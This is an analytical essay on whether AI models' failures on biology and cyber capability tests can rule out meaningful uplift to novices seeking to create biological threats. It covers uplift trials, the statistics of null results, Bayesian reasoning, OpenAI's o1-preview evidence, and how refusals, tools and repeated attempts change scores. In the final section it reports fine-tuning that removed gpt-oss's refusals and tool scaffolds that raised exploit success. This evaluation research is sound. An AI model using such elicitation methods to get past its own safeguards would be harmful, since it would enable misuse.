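If a model triples novices' success rate from 5% to 15%, a trial needs about 137 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. If the model only doubles the rate, to 10%, the trial needs about 430 in each group. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants in total. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would have about a 40% chance of detecting the tripling.

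### The first written trials

RAND and OpenAI both published trials in January 2024. For RAND's trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play malicious groups planning an attack. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

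Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack.

The trial had too few teams to support such a firm conclusion. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. Scores among the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and Mouton and colleagues thought a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also warned that the participants' limited expertise or the design of the exercise could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. One model refused many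 detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines, so the trial partly measured that model's safeguards.

It provides even less evidence about novices, because the researchers wanted someone with biology experience in each of the 12 teams. Two extra teams had little experience of biology or language models. Both used a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15 in the exercise. No similar team worked without a model, so their low scores don't show whether the model helped them.

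OpenAI's trial was larger and tested individuals. OpenAI randomly assigned the experts and the students to use either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone, with 25 people in each of the four groups. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. The graders didn't know who had used the model.

Access to the model raised accuracy more for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused at least one request in about a tenth of their conversations. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the safeguards, which makes the trial weaker evidence that models help experts more than novices. The students were also more educated and experienced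 than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis and so understated the risk.

The dispute is about a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one false positive even if the model has no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people. If that counts as 50 comparisons, the correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.1%, which is very hard to reach with 25 people on each side of a comparison.

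Marcus argued that this correction is for researchers who search through many results without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure. Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

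Some of these figures are less striking than they look. If five successes were distributed at random among 50 people, at least four would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus compared the lead on all five tasks to five coin flips landing the same way, but the same people did every task, so a group that happened to be stronger would tend to lead on all of them. He was right about the main analysis, though, because accuracy was the obvious thing to test, and a correction that reduces false alarms makes it easier to miss a real danger. OpenAI similarly wrote that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives in this kind of work.

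Marcus worried mainly about experts and found the results less alarming for non-experts, few of whom reached the score considered concerning, with or without GPT-4. But the trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit to non-experts.

A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore has the same weakness as a failed test, because it may mean only that the researchers didn't look hard enough. Walsh (2024), writing about both trials in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that nobody should treat the findings as conclusive. A trial can support the conclusion that a model gives no meaningful help only if its margin of error excludes any uplift large enough to matter, which requires enough participants and a decision about how much uplift matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what their trials have the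 power to show, which would at least let readers judge a null result for themselves.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims that AI caused an effect, along with estimates of the effect's size and uncertainty. In the example of a tripled success rate, this stricter level would raise the number of people needed in each group from about 137 to 233. The stricter level would suit testing a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive, but in a safety trial of fixed size it makes a dangerous effect easier to miss.

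*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a trial of a laboratory protocol on volunteers and concludes that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That could reveal a lot about how novices use a model. But a developer deciding whether to add safeguards before a release does need something close to a yes or no, and a detailed description of a few people isn't enough to estimate how often novices would succeed.

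### Using a few trials to calibrate many tests

SecureBio accepts that trials with people are better evidence than tests of models. It ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. But it doesn't accept that developers should ignore tests of models until trials are available.

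A well-powered trial costs millions of dollars, many times as much as a typical benchmark. SecureBio considers only one of the uplift trials so far large enough, a recent laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site. Trials are also slow. Researchers might repeat one every year, while developers release new models every few months, so the results usually describe a model that a better one has already replaced.

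This delay matters most when a trial finds no uplift. As a reader pointed out in a comment on SecureBio's article, if one model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. A null result is much less durable, because the next model may be good enough to help. Developers would most like to cite null results as evidence of safety, but they would have to repeat those trials most often.

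SecureBio suggests using a few good trials to find which cheap tests predict uplift. It calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection without waiting to see who falls ill. Researchers would search the trials' records for places where the model failed to help people avoid a common mistake, then check whether it also failed test questions about that technique. If a later model answered those questions correctly, it would probably have helped the participants more. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its test scores before releasing it.

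If a test's scores had predicted uplift in past trials, a low score could justify ruling out meaningful help to novices in some cases. It would be much better evidence than a low score on a test that is merely difficult. No published study seems to have checked yet whether test scores predict uplift in this way. A test that once predicted uplift could also stop doing so as models change. A model that gives clearer explanations, or that works from photographs, might help people more without scoring any higher on the test.

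The Amazon trial suggests that good correlates of uplift may be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues had specialists judge whether plans written with the model's help gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, then compared those ratings with the uplift in each field.

| Field | Plans with expert-level instructions | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
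| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

Chemistry and radiology had almost identical ratings, but the model gave material uplift only in radiology. Four fields are too few to establish a pattern, and the definition of material uplift was strict enough to miss smaller gains. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, so some of Marcus's criticism of OpenAI's results also applies to the negative results here. Even so, the trial is a reason to doubt that expert-quality instructions alone predict uplift well.

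Where no trial exists, some researchers ask experts to estimate what AI test scores imply about real-world risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which cybersecurity and AI specialists turned scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, into probabilities for part of a cyberattack scenario. The researchers called it a preliminary demonstration. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole models of how an attack might unfold. Experts estimate each quantity in a model at five levels of AI ability, each represented by a benchmark task. They first make their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and estimate again.

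This gives developers numbers much sooner than a trial would and makes the experts' assumptions easier to examine. But the estimates are still opinions about how test scores relate to real help, which is the point in dispute. An expert who accepts the rule-out inference will probably give a weak model a lower number than an expert who rejects it.

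## How far a failed test should move an estimate of risk

The three views differ partly on facts, such as how much novices gain from a model that scores below experts. But people who agree on the facts can still draw the wrong conclusion from a failed test, because the reasoning is easy to get backwards.

### Which "if" the inference needs

To conclude from a failed test that a model can't help a novice, we have to assume that any model that could help would pass. The inability arguments of Clymer and colleagues depend on this assumption, and Goemans and colleagues call a substitute task adequate only if failing it implies that the danger is of no concern.

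Even if every model that passes the test can help a novice, we can't infer from that whether a model that fails can help. Similarly, anyone who can run a marathon can run for a bus, but so can many people who can't run a marathon. Concluding that a model can't help because it failed would be what logicians call denying the antecedent: reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "P is false" to "Q is false". We can validly infer failure at the harder task from failure at the easier one, since a person who can't run for a bus can't run a marathon.

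As a test gets harder, it becomes more plausible that any model that passes could help a novice, but also more plausible that some models that could help would fail. A failure on a harder test should therefore lower an estimate of risk by less, while a pass should raise it by more.

A logically invalid argument can still have a conclusion that is probably true. Luciano Floridi's *Logical Fallacies as Informational Shortcuts* treats the fallacy of denying the antecedent as Bayes' theorem with some of the probabilities left out. Suppose an email filter blocks every email that contains a virus. Someone who concludes that an email without a virus will get through is denying the antecedent, because the filter might block clean emails too. But if it blocks only 5% of clean emails, the conclusion is right 95% of the time.

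Whether a failed test is a good reason to think a model is safe depends on what share of the models that fail could still help a novice. Safety cases tend to obscure this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that they usually make yes-or-no claims, which leaves decision-makers asking how confident to be. The paper recommends expressing that confidence as a probability.

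### Putting numbers on a failure

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability after new evidence. Let H mean that the model can give novices meaningful help, and F that it fails the test. Then

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the chance estimated before the test that the model can help, and P(not H) is 1 − P(H). P(F | H) is the chance that a model that can help fails the test, and P(F | not H) is the chance that a model that can't help fails it. P(H | F) is the chance that a model can help given that it failed.

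In an invented example, a model has a 30% chance of being able to give a novice meaningful help, as estimated before testing. On an easy, relevant test, models that can help fail 5% of the time and models that can't help fail 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 300 can help, and 15 of those fail. Of the 700 that can't help, 490 fail. So 15 of the 505 failing models can help, and a failure lowers the estimated chance from 30% to about 3%.

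On a very hard test, models that can help a novice might fail 80% of the time and the others 99%. If 300 out of 1,000 models can help, 240 of those would fail, along with 693 of the other 700. A failure would then lower the chance that a model can help only from 30% to about 26% (240 out of 933), because most models fail whether or not they can help.

The hard test is much more informative when a model passes. Of the models that would pass it, 60 are helpful and 7 are not, so a pass raises the chance that a model is helpful to about 90%. A pass on the easy test raises that chance to only about 58%.

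Doctors face the same trade-off when they choose the cut-off for a blood test. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. If a man has a 50% chance of having cancer before the test, a result below a cut-off of 1.1 nanograms per millilitre lowers that chance to about 30%. A result below 4.1 lowers it only to about 46%, and a result below 10.1 leaves it at 49.8%, because a test with that cut-off misses more than 99% of cancers. Failing an expert-level test would likewise barely lower the estimate of a model's risk if almost no dangerous model could pass it.

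The risk that remains after a failed test depends as much on the prior as on the test. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that the rule taught to medical students, that a negative result on a sensitive test rules out a disease, holds only when the disease is fairly rare. If the prior in the AI example were 80%, failing the easy test would still leave a 22% chance that the model could help. If the prior were 5%, failing the hard test would leave about a 4% chance. In the second case, a developer could accurately report a failed test and a low risk, even though almost all of the confidence came from the prior.

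How badly the model failed also matters. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, explains that a test can have more than two results, each of which changes the probability by a different amount. Suppose that 60% of helpful models score just below the experts on the hard test and 20% score far below, while 9% of other models score just below and 90% score far below. A score far below the experts then lowers the chance that the model is helpful from 30% to about 9%, but a score just below them raises it to about 74%, even though both scores count as failures. Righetti therefore looks for a test that is clearly easier than helping a novice and that the model clearly fails.

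### Nobody has measured the real rates

The rates in the AI example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for VCT or any other test in developers' safety reports. To do so, researchers would need trials showing how much each of a range of models helps novices, and could then count how many of the helpful models failed the test. There are far too few trials for that. SecureBio calls the link between test scores and potential harm "poorly understood".

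*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring tasks by how similar they are, then checking whether results on safe substitutes predict results on similar tasks. Researchers would extend their findings to less similar tasks, including dangerous ones, only if the predictions were good enough. The paper's example of a threshold is predictions that explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data, which could still leave nearly three-quarters unexplained.

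Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, take a theoretical approach. They place models and tests on a single scale of danger. Let T be the threshold that worries a developer, y the model's true level of danger, and r(u) how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the model is past the threshold, the chance that the tests fail to show it is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y

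The chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold falls as the model moves further past it, and as the tests between the threshold and the model's true level become more sensitive. Tests aimed above that level don't help, because the model always fails them. A developer whose tests all lie far above the threshold would therefore miss every model that had only just crossed it. Bova and colleagues expect that it will usually be hard to put accurate numbers into their model of testing.

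For now, estimates can rely on expert judgement, but experts disagree. In the cybersecurity workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware, which was 25% without a model. They then considered the group's chance with help from a model. The hardest task this model could solve had taken the fastest human team about four hours. One discussion group put the chance at 55% to 60%, because many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group said 33%, because they thought isolated exercises had little in common with the messy work of a real attack. Only a handful of experts gave estimates, so the numbers mean little. But someone who thinks success at these exercises shows little about real attacks should not be very reassured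 when a model fails them.

### What a second failed test adds

Developers usually run several tests, and a model looks safer if it fails all of them than if it fails just one. How much safer depends on whether the tests give misleading results for the same reasons.

Suppose the model in the example fails a second easy test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, a helpful model that failed the first test is no more likely than any other helpful model to fail the second. So only 5% of the 15 helpful models that failed the first test will also fail the second, compared with 70% of the 490 unhelpful ones. The chance that the model can help drops from about 3% to about 0.2%.

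But the two tests might share a flaw, such as a question format that hides what models can do. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, almost all 505 models fail again, and the chance that a model failing both is helpful stays at about 3%. Partial overlap also makes the second test much less informative. If half of the 15 helpful models fail again, and the 490 unhelpful ones still fail 70% of the time, the chance falls only to about 2%.

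Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied the same problem. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a case that combines tests that found no failures with a proof that the software met its specification. An error in the specification could undermine both. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been, whereas the independent second test above cuts it to less than a tenth.

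Littlewood and Wright also found that a second line of evidence could sometimes reduce confidence in a claim even when it fully supported that claim. In the AI example, this happens if the flaw makes all 15 helpful models fail again but only 70% of the others do. A second failure is then more common among helpful models, so it slightly raises the chance that a model can help, to about 4%.

A developer whose model fails VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP has much less than three independent reasons for confidence, because all three tests use written questions and the developer may run them with the same prompts and tools. Littlewood and Wright note that independence has proved "extremely elusive" in the design of reliable systems, and suspect that the same may be true of safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate confidence differently depending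 on how independent the parts of an argument are. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* recommends combining methods "whose weaknesses are independent". A written test and a trial with novices would come closer to that, though a trial can miss an effect for other reasons.

### When a small chance is still too large

Deciding what to do about a 3% chance requires a judgement about costs. Suppose that wrongly clearing a model that can help novices is R times as costly as wrongly restricting one that can't. If p is the chance that the model can help, the expected cost of clearing it is p × R, and the expected cost of restricting it is 1 − p. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

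p > 1 / (1 + R)

If clearing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as restricting a safe one (R = 100), restriction is warranted when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. At 3%, the expected harm is about 3 units from clearing the model and a little under 1 from restricting it. So a model's failure on an easy test can be strong evidence, cutting the risk to a tenth of what it was, and still not justify release without further safeguards.

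The table gives the value of R at which restricting the model and clearing it are equally bad. Restriction is warranted if wrongly clearing the model is harmful enough to put R above that value.

| Evidence | Chance that the model can help | Break-even value of R |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | 2.3 |
| One failed hard test | 26% | 2.9 |
| One failed easy test | 3% | 33 |
| Two failed easy tests, nearly identical | 3% | 33 |
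| Two failed easy tests, independent | 0.2% | 457 |

One objection is that this makes it too easy to justify restrictions. If someone sets R high enough, no realistic amount of testing could clear a model. Restrictions may also deprive researchers of help with legitimate work on vaccines and reduce companies' revenue. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers unnecessarily. Repeated false alarms could make people less likely to act on a justified warning.

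These are good reasons to argue about R, but testing can't determine its value. Even SecureBio, which stresses the harm of a wrong clearance, gives no figure for R. Silveira and colleagues likewise say that in medicine, which kind of error matters more is a clinical question, not a statistical one. Goemans and colleagues regard the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that has to take a model's benefits into account. A developer would clear the model at 3% if R were 20, but would restrict it even after it had failed two independent easy tests if R were 1,000.

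R also depends on the restriction. Withholding a model from everyone has large downsides, so it is justified only if the chance of danger is fairly high. A filter that blocks a narrow set of virology questions, with exceptions for vetted researchers, has much smaller downsides. If it would prevent most of the harm, it could be worthwhile even when the chance of danger is well below 1%.

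## Whether the tests are easier than helping a novice

Failing a test is most convincing as evidence that an AI cannot give a novice meaningful help when the test is easier than giving that help, but developers rarely explain why they think their tests are easier. The fullest public attempt to check one developer's reasoning dates from autumn 2024, after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Current models are far more capable, and OpenAI has since rewritten the framework it was applying, but the company published enough results for an outsider to check its argument.

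### The claim about o1-preview

In the system card for the o1 models, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview as medium risk because tests had found that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company also wrote that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because creating one takes hands-on laboratory skills that models can't replace.

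The second claim was important because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model rated medium once safeguards were in place, but not one rated high. A model that enabled people with basic biology training to create such a threat would have been rated high.

OpenAI released o1-preview before it had finished developing a real laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Two were parts of LAB-Bench, which OpenAI called an "early indicator" of success at laboratory tasks, and the third covered tacit knowledge.

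Righetti examined this evidence soon after the release. He argued that the tests would support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and if o1-preview clearly failed them.

### Three tests against two conditions

ProtocolQA, in which the model finds errors planted in laboratory protocols, meets the first condition fairly well. Righetti thought it plausibly harder than many textbook exams but still easier than real laboratory work, especially because it was multiple-choice. But o1-preview didn't fail it. OpenAI reported 73.1% for a near-final version and 81% for the final one. FutureHouse's human experts, who could search the internet, had scored about 79%. The gap between the final version and the experts amounts to about two of the 108 questions, so they were level. OpenAI did not put the experts' score beside the model's.

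ProtocolQA was also the test that reassured the chief executive in Righetti's story. Righetti wrote the story in August 2024, weeks before OpenAI published o1-preview's results.

OpenAI made the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The answers were meant to be obscure to people outside the field, or to anyone who had not tried the protocol. Righetti thought this test was harder than ProtocolQA, but that clearly failing it would still be decent evidence that a model couldn't help a novice in the laboratory. GPT-4o and the version of o1-preview with the final safety training both scored 66.7%. The version without that training scored 69.1%, which OpenAI described as "non-trivially outperforming" GPT-4o.

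OpenAI initially gave no expert score for this test, so outsiders couldn't tell whether 69.1% was a failure. Righetti pointed out that hard multiple-choice tests often contain flawed questions, which limit how well anyone can do, and that the model might already match the experts. Three months later, OpenAI's system card for the full version of o1 gave two expert baselines, 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. Every model, including o1-preview, beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus.

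The only clear failure was on Cloning Scenarios, where experts scored about 60% and guessing would give 20%. OpenAI reported 39.4% for o1-preview without safety training and 36.4% with it. The 39.4% score means 13 right answers out of only 33, so the margin of error runs from about 25% to 56%. Even the upper end is below the experts' score, though not by much.

Righetti doubted that this test was easier than helping a novice. Experts needed specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and still got four in ten wrong. Many questions require keeping exact track of details, such as how long a piece of DNA will be after several steps. Some biological weapons involve no cloning. A novice could also ask the model about one part of a problem at a time, and OpenAI had already reported that novices gained a lot from GPT-4o on long questions that it seemed to answer badly on its own.

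The scores are another reason to doubt the test's relevance. GPT-4o also scored 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios, even though the final o1-preview beat it by almost 24 points on ProtocolQA. If a model is much better at troubleshooting but scores no higher on a test, that test probably measures little of what a beginner with a failed experiment needs.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview | Comparison | Clear failure? |
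|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | 81% | Experts about 79% | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Possibly | 69.1% | GPT-4o 66.7%, no expert score at the time | Impossible to tell |
| Cloning Scenarios | Doubtful | 39.4% | Experts about 60%, guessing 20% | Yes |

So o1-preview clearly failed only the test least relevant to coaching a beginner, and it matched the experts on the test most likely to be easier than coaching. This doesn't show that o1-preview could have helped a novice make a weapon. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether it could, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could tell either. He also credited OpenAI with publishing more than its competitors.

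Another result in the same system card was less reassuring. Biologists with PhDs compared o1-preview's answers to questions about biological threats with some of the best answers written by human experts. In 74% of comparisons, they judged the model's procedure easier to carry out in a laboratory. They only read the procedures, and one that looks easy to a PhD biologist may be too hard for a beginner. Still, a model's ability to write clear instructions is closer to what a beginner needs from it than its ability to keep track of DNA fragments.

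### Why the failures come from harder and harder tests

There is a general reason to expect this pattern. Suppose all biology tests and the job of helping a novice are on one scale of difficulty, with the tests at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and the job at 50. A model with an ability of 30 fails the test at 40, which is good evidence that it can't do the job. A model with an ability of 65 can do the job but fails the test at 80, so the developer has a failed test to report in both cases.

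On a scale like this, if a model can help a novice, every test it fails is harder than helping. The easiest test that a model fails is therefore the one that matters, and as models improve, they fail only harder tests.

AI models have improved quickly on biology tests. Righetti cites work by the UK's AI Safety Institute, which gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On a harder set of questions, models in 2024 did as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each. Ho and Berg plotted scores on most of the public biology benchmarks and found that models were mostly below the experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025.

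A test stops being useful for ruling out danger well before it is saturated. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic called VCT saturated because Claude Opus 4 had beaten the expert baseline. They thought calling it saturated was probably a mistake, since no model had yet reached 50%. Even so, Anthropic could no longer cite a below-expert score on VCT to rule out danger.

According to *LABBench2*, models have also steadily improved on Cloning Scenarios and now surpass the human score. But FutureHouse thought its experts could have scored higher if they had tried harder.

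The newest cloning tests are much more demanding. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes 65 tasks based on real laboratory notebooks and published studies. Most of the team work for Benchling, which makes software that biologists use to keep such notebooks. In 50 of the tasks, the model has to write a complete plan for building a given piece of DNA from a list of materials. The plan passes only if every step works in a computer simulation and the product exactly matches the target. In the other 15 tasks, the model has to decide which pieces of DNA are needed to answer a scientific question. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 30.6%, and the seven other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%.

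In 2024 o1-preview scored 39.4% on a cloning test that asked multiple-choice questions about narrow parts of a plan. In 2026 Astra, a far more capable model, scored 30.6% on a test that required the whole plan, so the lower score doesn't show that models got worse at cloning. Astra's score shows that it often can't plan such work without error, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Astra could help a beginner.

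How o1-preview compared with experts depended on which troubleshooting test OpenAI used. In December, within three months of o1-preview's release, OpenAI's list of biology tests for the full o1 no longer included Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI had also rewritten ProtocolQA so that models had to answer in their own words. It gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, whose median score was 42% and consensus score 57%. Every model scored below both, including o1-preview, which had matched the experts on the multiple-choice version. On BioLP-Bench, a published test in a similar format, o1-preview came closer to the experts, scoring 36% against their average of 38.4%.

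OpenAI repeated its September statement about non-experts word for word. It had good reasons to improve its tests, and nothing suggests that it was looking for a failure. But if a developer replaces each test once its models pass, it will usually have a failed test to report, whatever those models can do.

Righetti proposed building harder tests to prove that a model is dangerous, not to rule it out, so his proposal is consistent with his criticism of OpenAI. One reader replied that developers should have several levels of test, each matched to a different level of danger. That still wouldn't help them rule out danger from a model that passes all the easy tests.

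### When a harder test is also more realistic

Defenders of the newer tests can argue that these tests are harder because they are closer to real work. A beginner whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible causes that includes the right one. The rewritten ProtocolQA describes a common procedure with a serious error in it, reports what went wrong and asks for a fix. OpenAI called this version "harder and more realistic", which seems fair. A model that can't correct serious errors in common procedures probably couldn't coach a novice well in the laboratory. The December result was therefore better evidence for OpenAI's claim than any of the three September results.

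*LABBench2* makes a similar case. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The paper attributes the drop to more realistic conditions, such as having to write an answer, open a file or find a source.

Some of these changes matter more to a beginner than others.

| What makes the test harder | Example | Would a beginner need the model to do this? |
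|---|---|---|
| No list of answers to choose from | Rewritten ProtocolQA | Yes |
| The model has to find a DNA sequence in a database | Some *LABBench2* tasks | Sometimes, though the beginner could look for it |
| One mistake anywhere fails the whole plan | *BenchBench-Cloning* planning tasks | Partly, because the beginner may be able to try again |
| The model has to choose the right comparisons for a new experiment | *BenchBench-Cloning* design tasks | Rarely, if the beginner is copying a known method |

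The mistakes that Sivakumar and colleagues found illustrate the difference. Some plans combined materials and steps that would not work together, which a molecular biologist would ordinarily foresee. A beginner probably wouldn't, so these failures are relevant to whether an AI can help a novice. One design task required five pieces of DNA. Of the 39 answers, 38 had the first four right, but all 39 failed because they left out the fifth, a control needed to interpret the results. That omission matters to a researcher testing a hypothesis, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to reproduce a known product.

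Astra succeeded in 27% of its attempts at the 50 planning tasks, but it solved 36 of them at least once in ten attempts. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the higher figure as an upper limit, because a user would have to recognise the correct plan. A scientist might manage that by comparing the ten plans, but a beginner would have more trouble without software to check them.

Even the more realistic tests leave out much of what coaching a beginner involves. *LABBench2* acknowledges that its tasks omit physical laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that last for days or weeks. In those respects the tests are easier than coaching, though many of a beginner's problems may be simpler than the test problems.

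### How to show that one task is easier than another

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, gives an invented example of how a developer could justify a rule-out. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. The developer argues that answering the questions is easier than giving real laboratory help because they are multiple choice. In the example, 60% is the score of human novices, who are science and engineering undergraduates. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and leads to more testing.

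This differs from how OpenAI used its tests in 2024, because the model has to do worse than novices, not just worse than experts. OpenAI reported no novice score for any of its three tests. Without one, even the clear failure on Cloning Scenarios is hard to interpret. The score of 39.4% is nearly twice what guessing would give, and a novice might do little better than guess.

Setting the pass threshold in advance also makes it harder for a developer to switch to another test after the model's unwelcome pass. But it doesn't guarantee that the test is relevant. In the invented example, the developer admits that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use.

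Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their substitute tasks with expert opinion or with experiments that establish human baselines. Expert opinion is easier to get, but research on teaching gives reason to doubt experts' judgment of what beginners find hard.

Researchers could test more directly whether passing an expert-level test is necessary for helping a novice by giving the test to people who are good at guiding beginners through laboratory tasks. If passing is necessary, nearly all of these people should pass. That seems unlikely when the pass mark is the median expert's score, because about half of the experts fall below it. Virologists who score below the median can presumably still teach a beginner something useful.

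To make the comparison fair, the human coaches should communicate only in writing, since a chatbot can't demonstrate a technique or take over when the beginner gets stuck. If coaches who had scored below the pass mark still helped beginners complete the task, the pass mark would be too high for a failing score to rule out meaningful help.

Such an experiment would show which task is easier for people, but the order may be different for models. According to *LABBench2*, models often make mistakes when handling long DNA sequences exactly, even if the operation is simple, and they do much better with suitable software. A model might therefore explain a technique well to a beginner but fail a test because it got a few letters of a sequence wrong. A human expert with the usual software would be less likely to show this combination.

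To learn whether the tests are easier for models than helping a novice, researchers would need to run trials with many models, the same trials they would need to measure a test's error rates. But a single model that failed the test and clearly helped novices would show that failing doesn't rule out meaningful help. If none of the failing models helped, that would support the inference that a model that fails can't help, but only weakly until researchers had tried many of them.

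## Whether the model really failed

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download and modify. On long questions about how to create a biological threat, human experts scored about 20% and gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that when OpenAI trained a copy further, partly to stop it refusing, the copy scored higher than the experts.

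So the original score was not evidence that gpt-oss lacked the knowledge. Refusals are easy to spot, but evaluators can underestimate a model in less obvious ways. They can also set the passing threshold so high that a model able to help a novice would fail. A developer who wants to use a failed test to rule out danger therefore has to show that the evaluators brought out the model's ability and set a sensible threshold.

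### How tools and repeated attempts change a score

Cybersecurity provides a clear example. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tests of whether a model could find and trigger flaws in short programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard because the model received a whole program and had to give a single answer, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first.

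Glazunov and Brand ran the tests again with their own software, Naptime, which let the model reason at length, look through the code, run small scripts and watch how the program behaved. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and Naptime automatically checked whether the attempt had worked. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper on tests involving buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. It scored 1.00 with Naptime and 20 attempts at each problem.

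Glazunov and Brand also gave the model 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, so readers can separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying again.

| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from them. Its best-of-20 score rose only from 0.19 with the original prompt to 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models had trouble carrying out so many steps reliably. A small change in wording could still matter a great deal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after they added a sentence telling it there was a flaw to find and exploit.

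Some of the improvement on a second set of tests came from a flaw in the tests. The top score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that a number of the problems had a much easier, unintended solution. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

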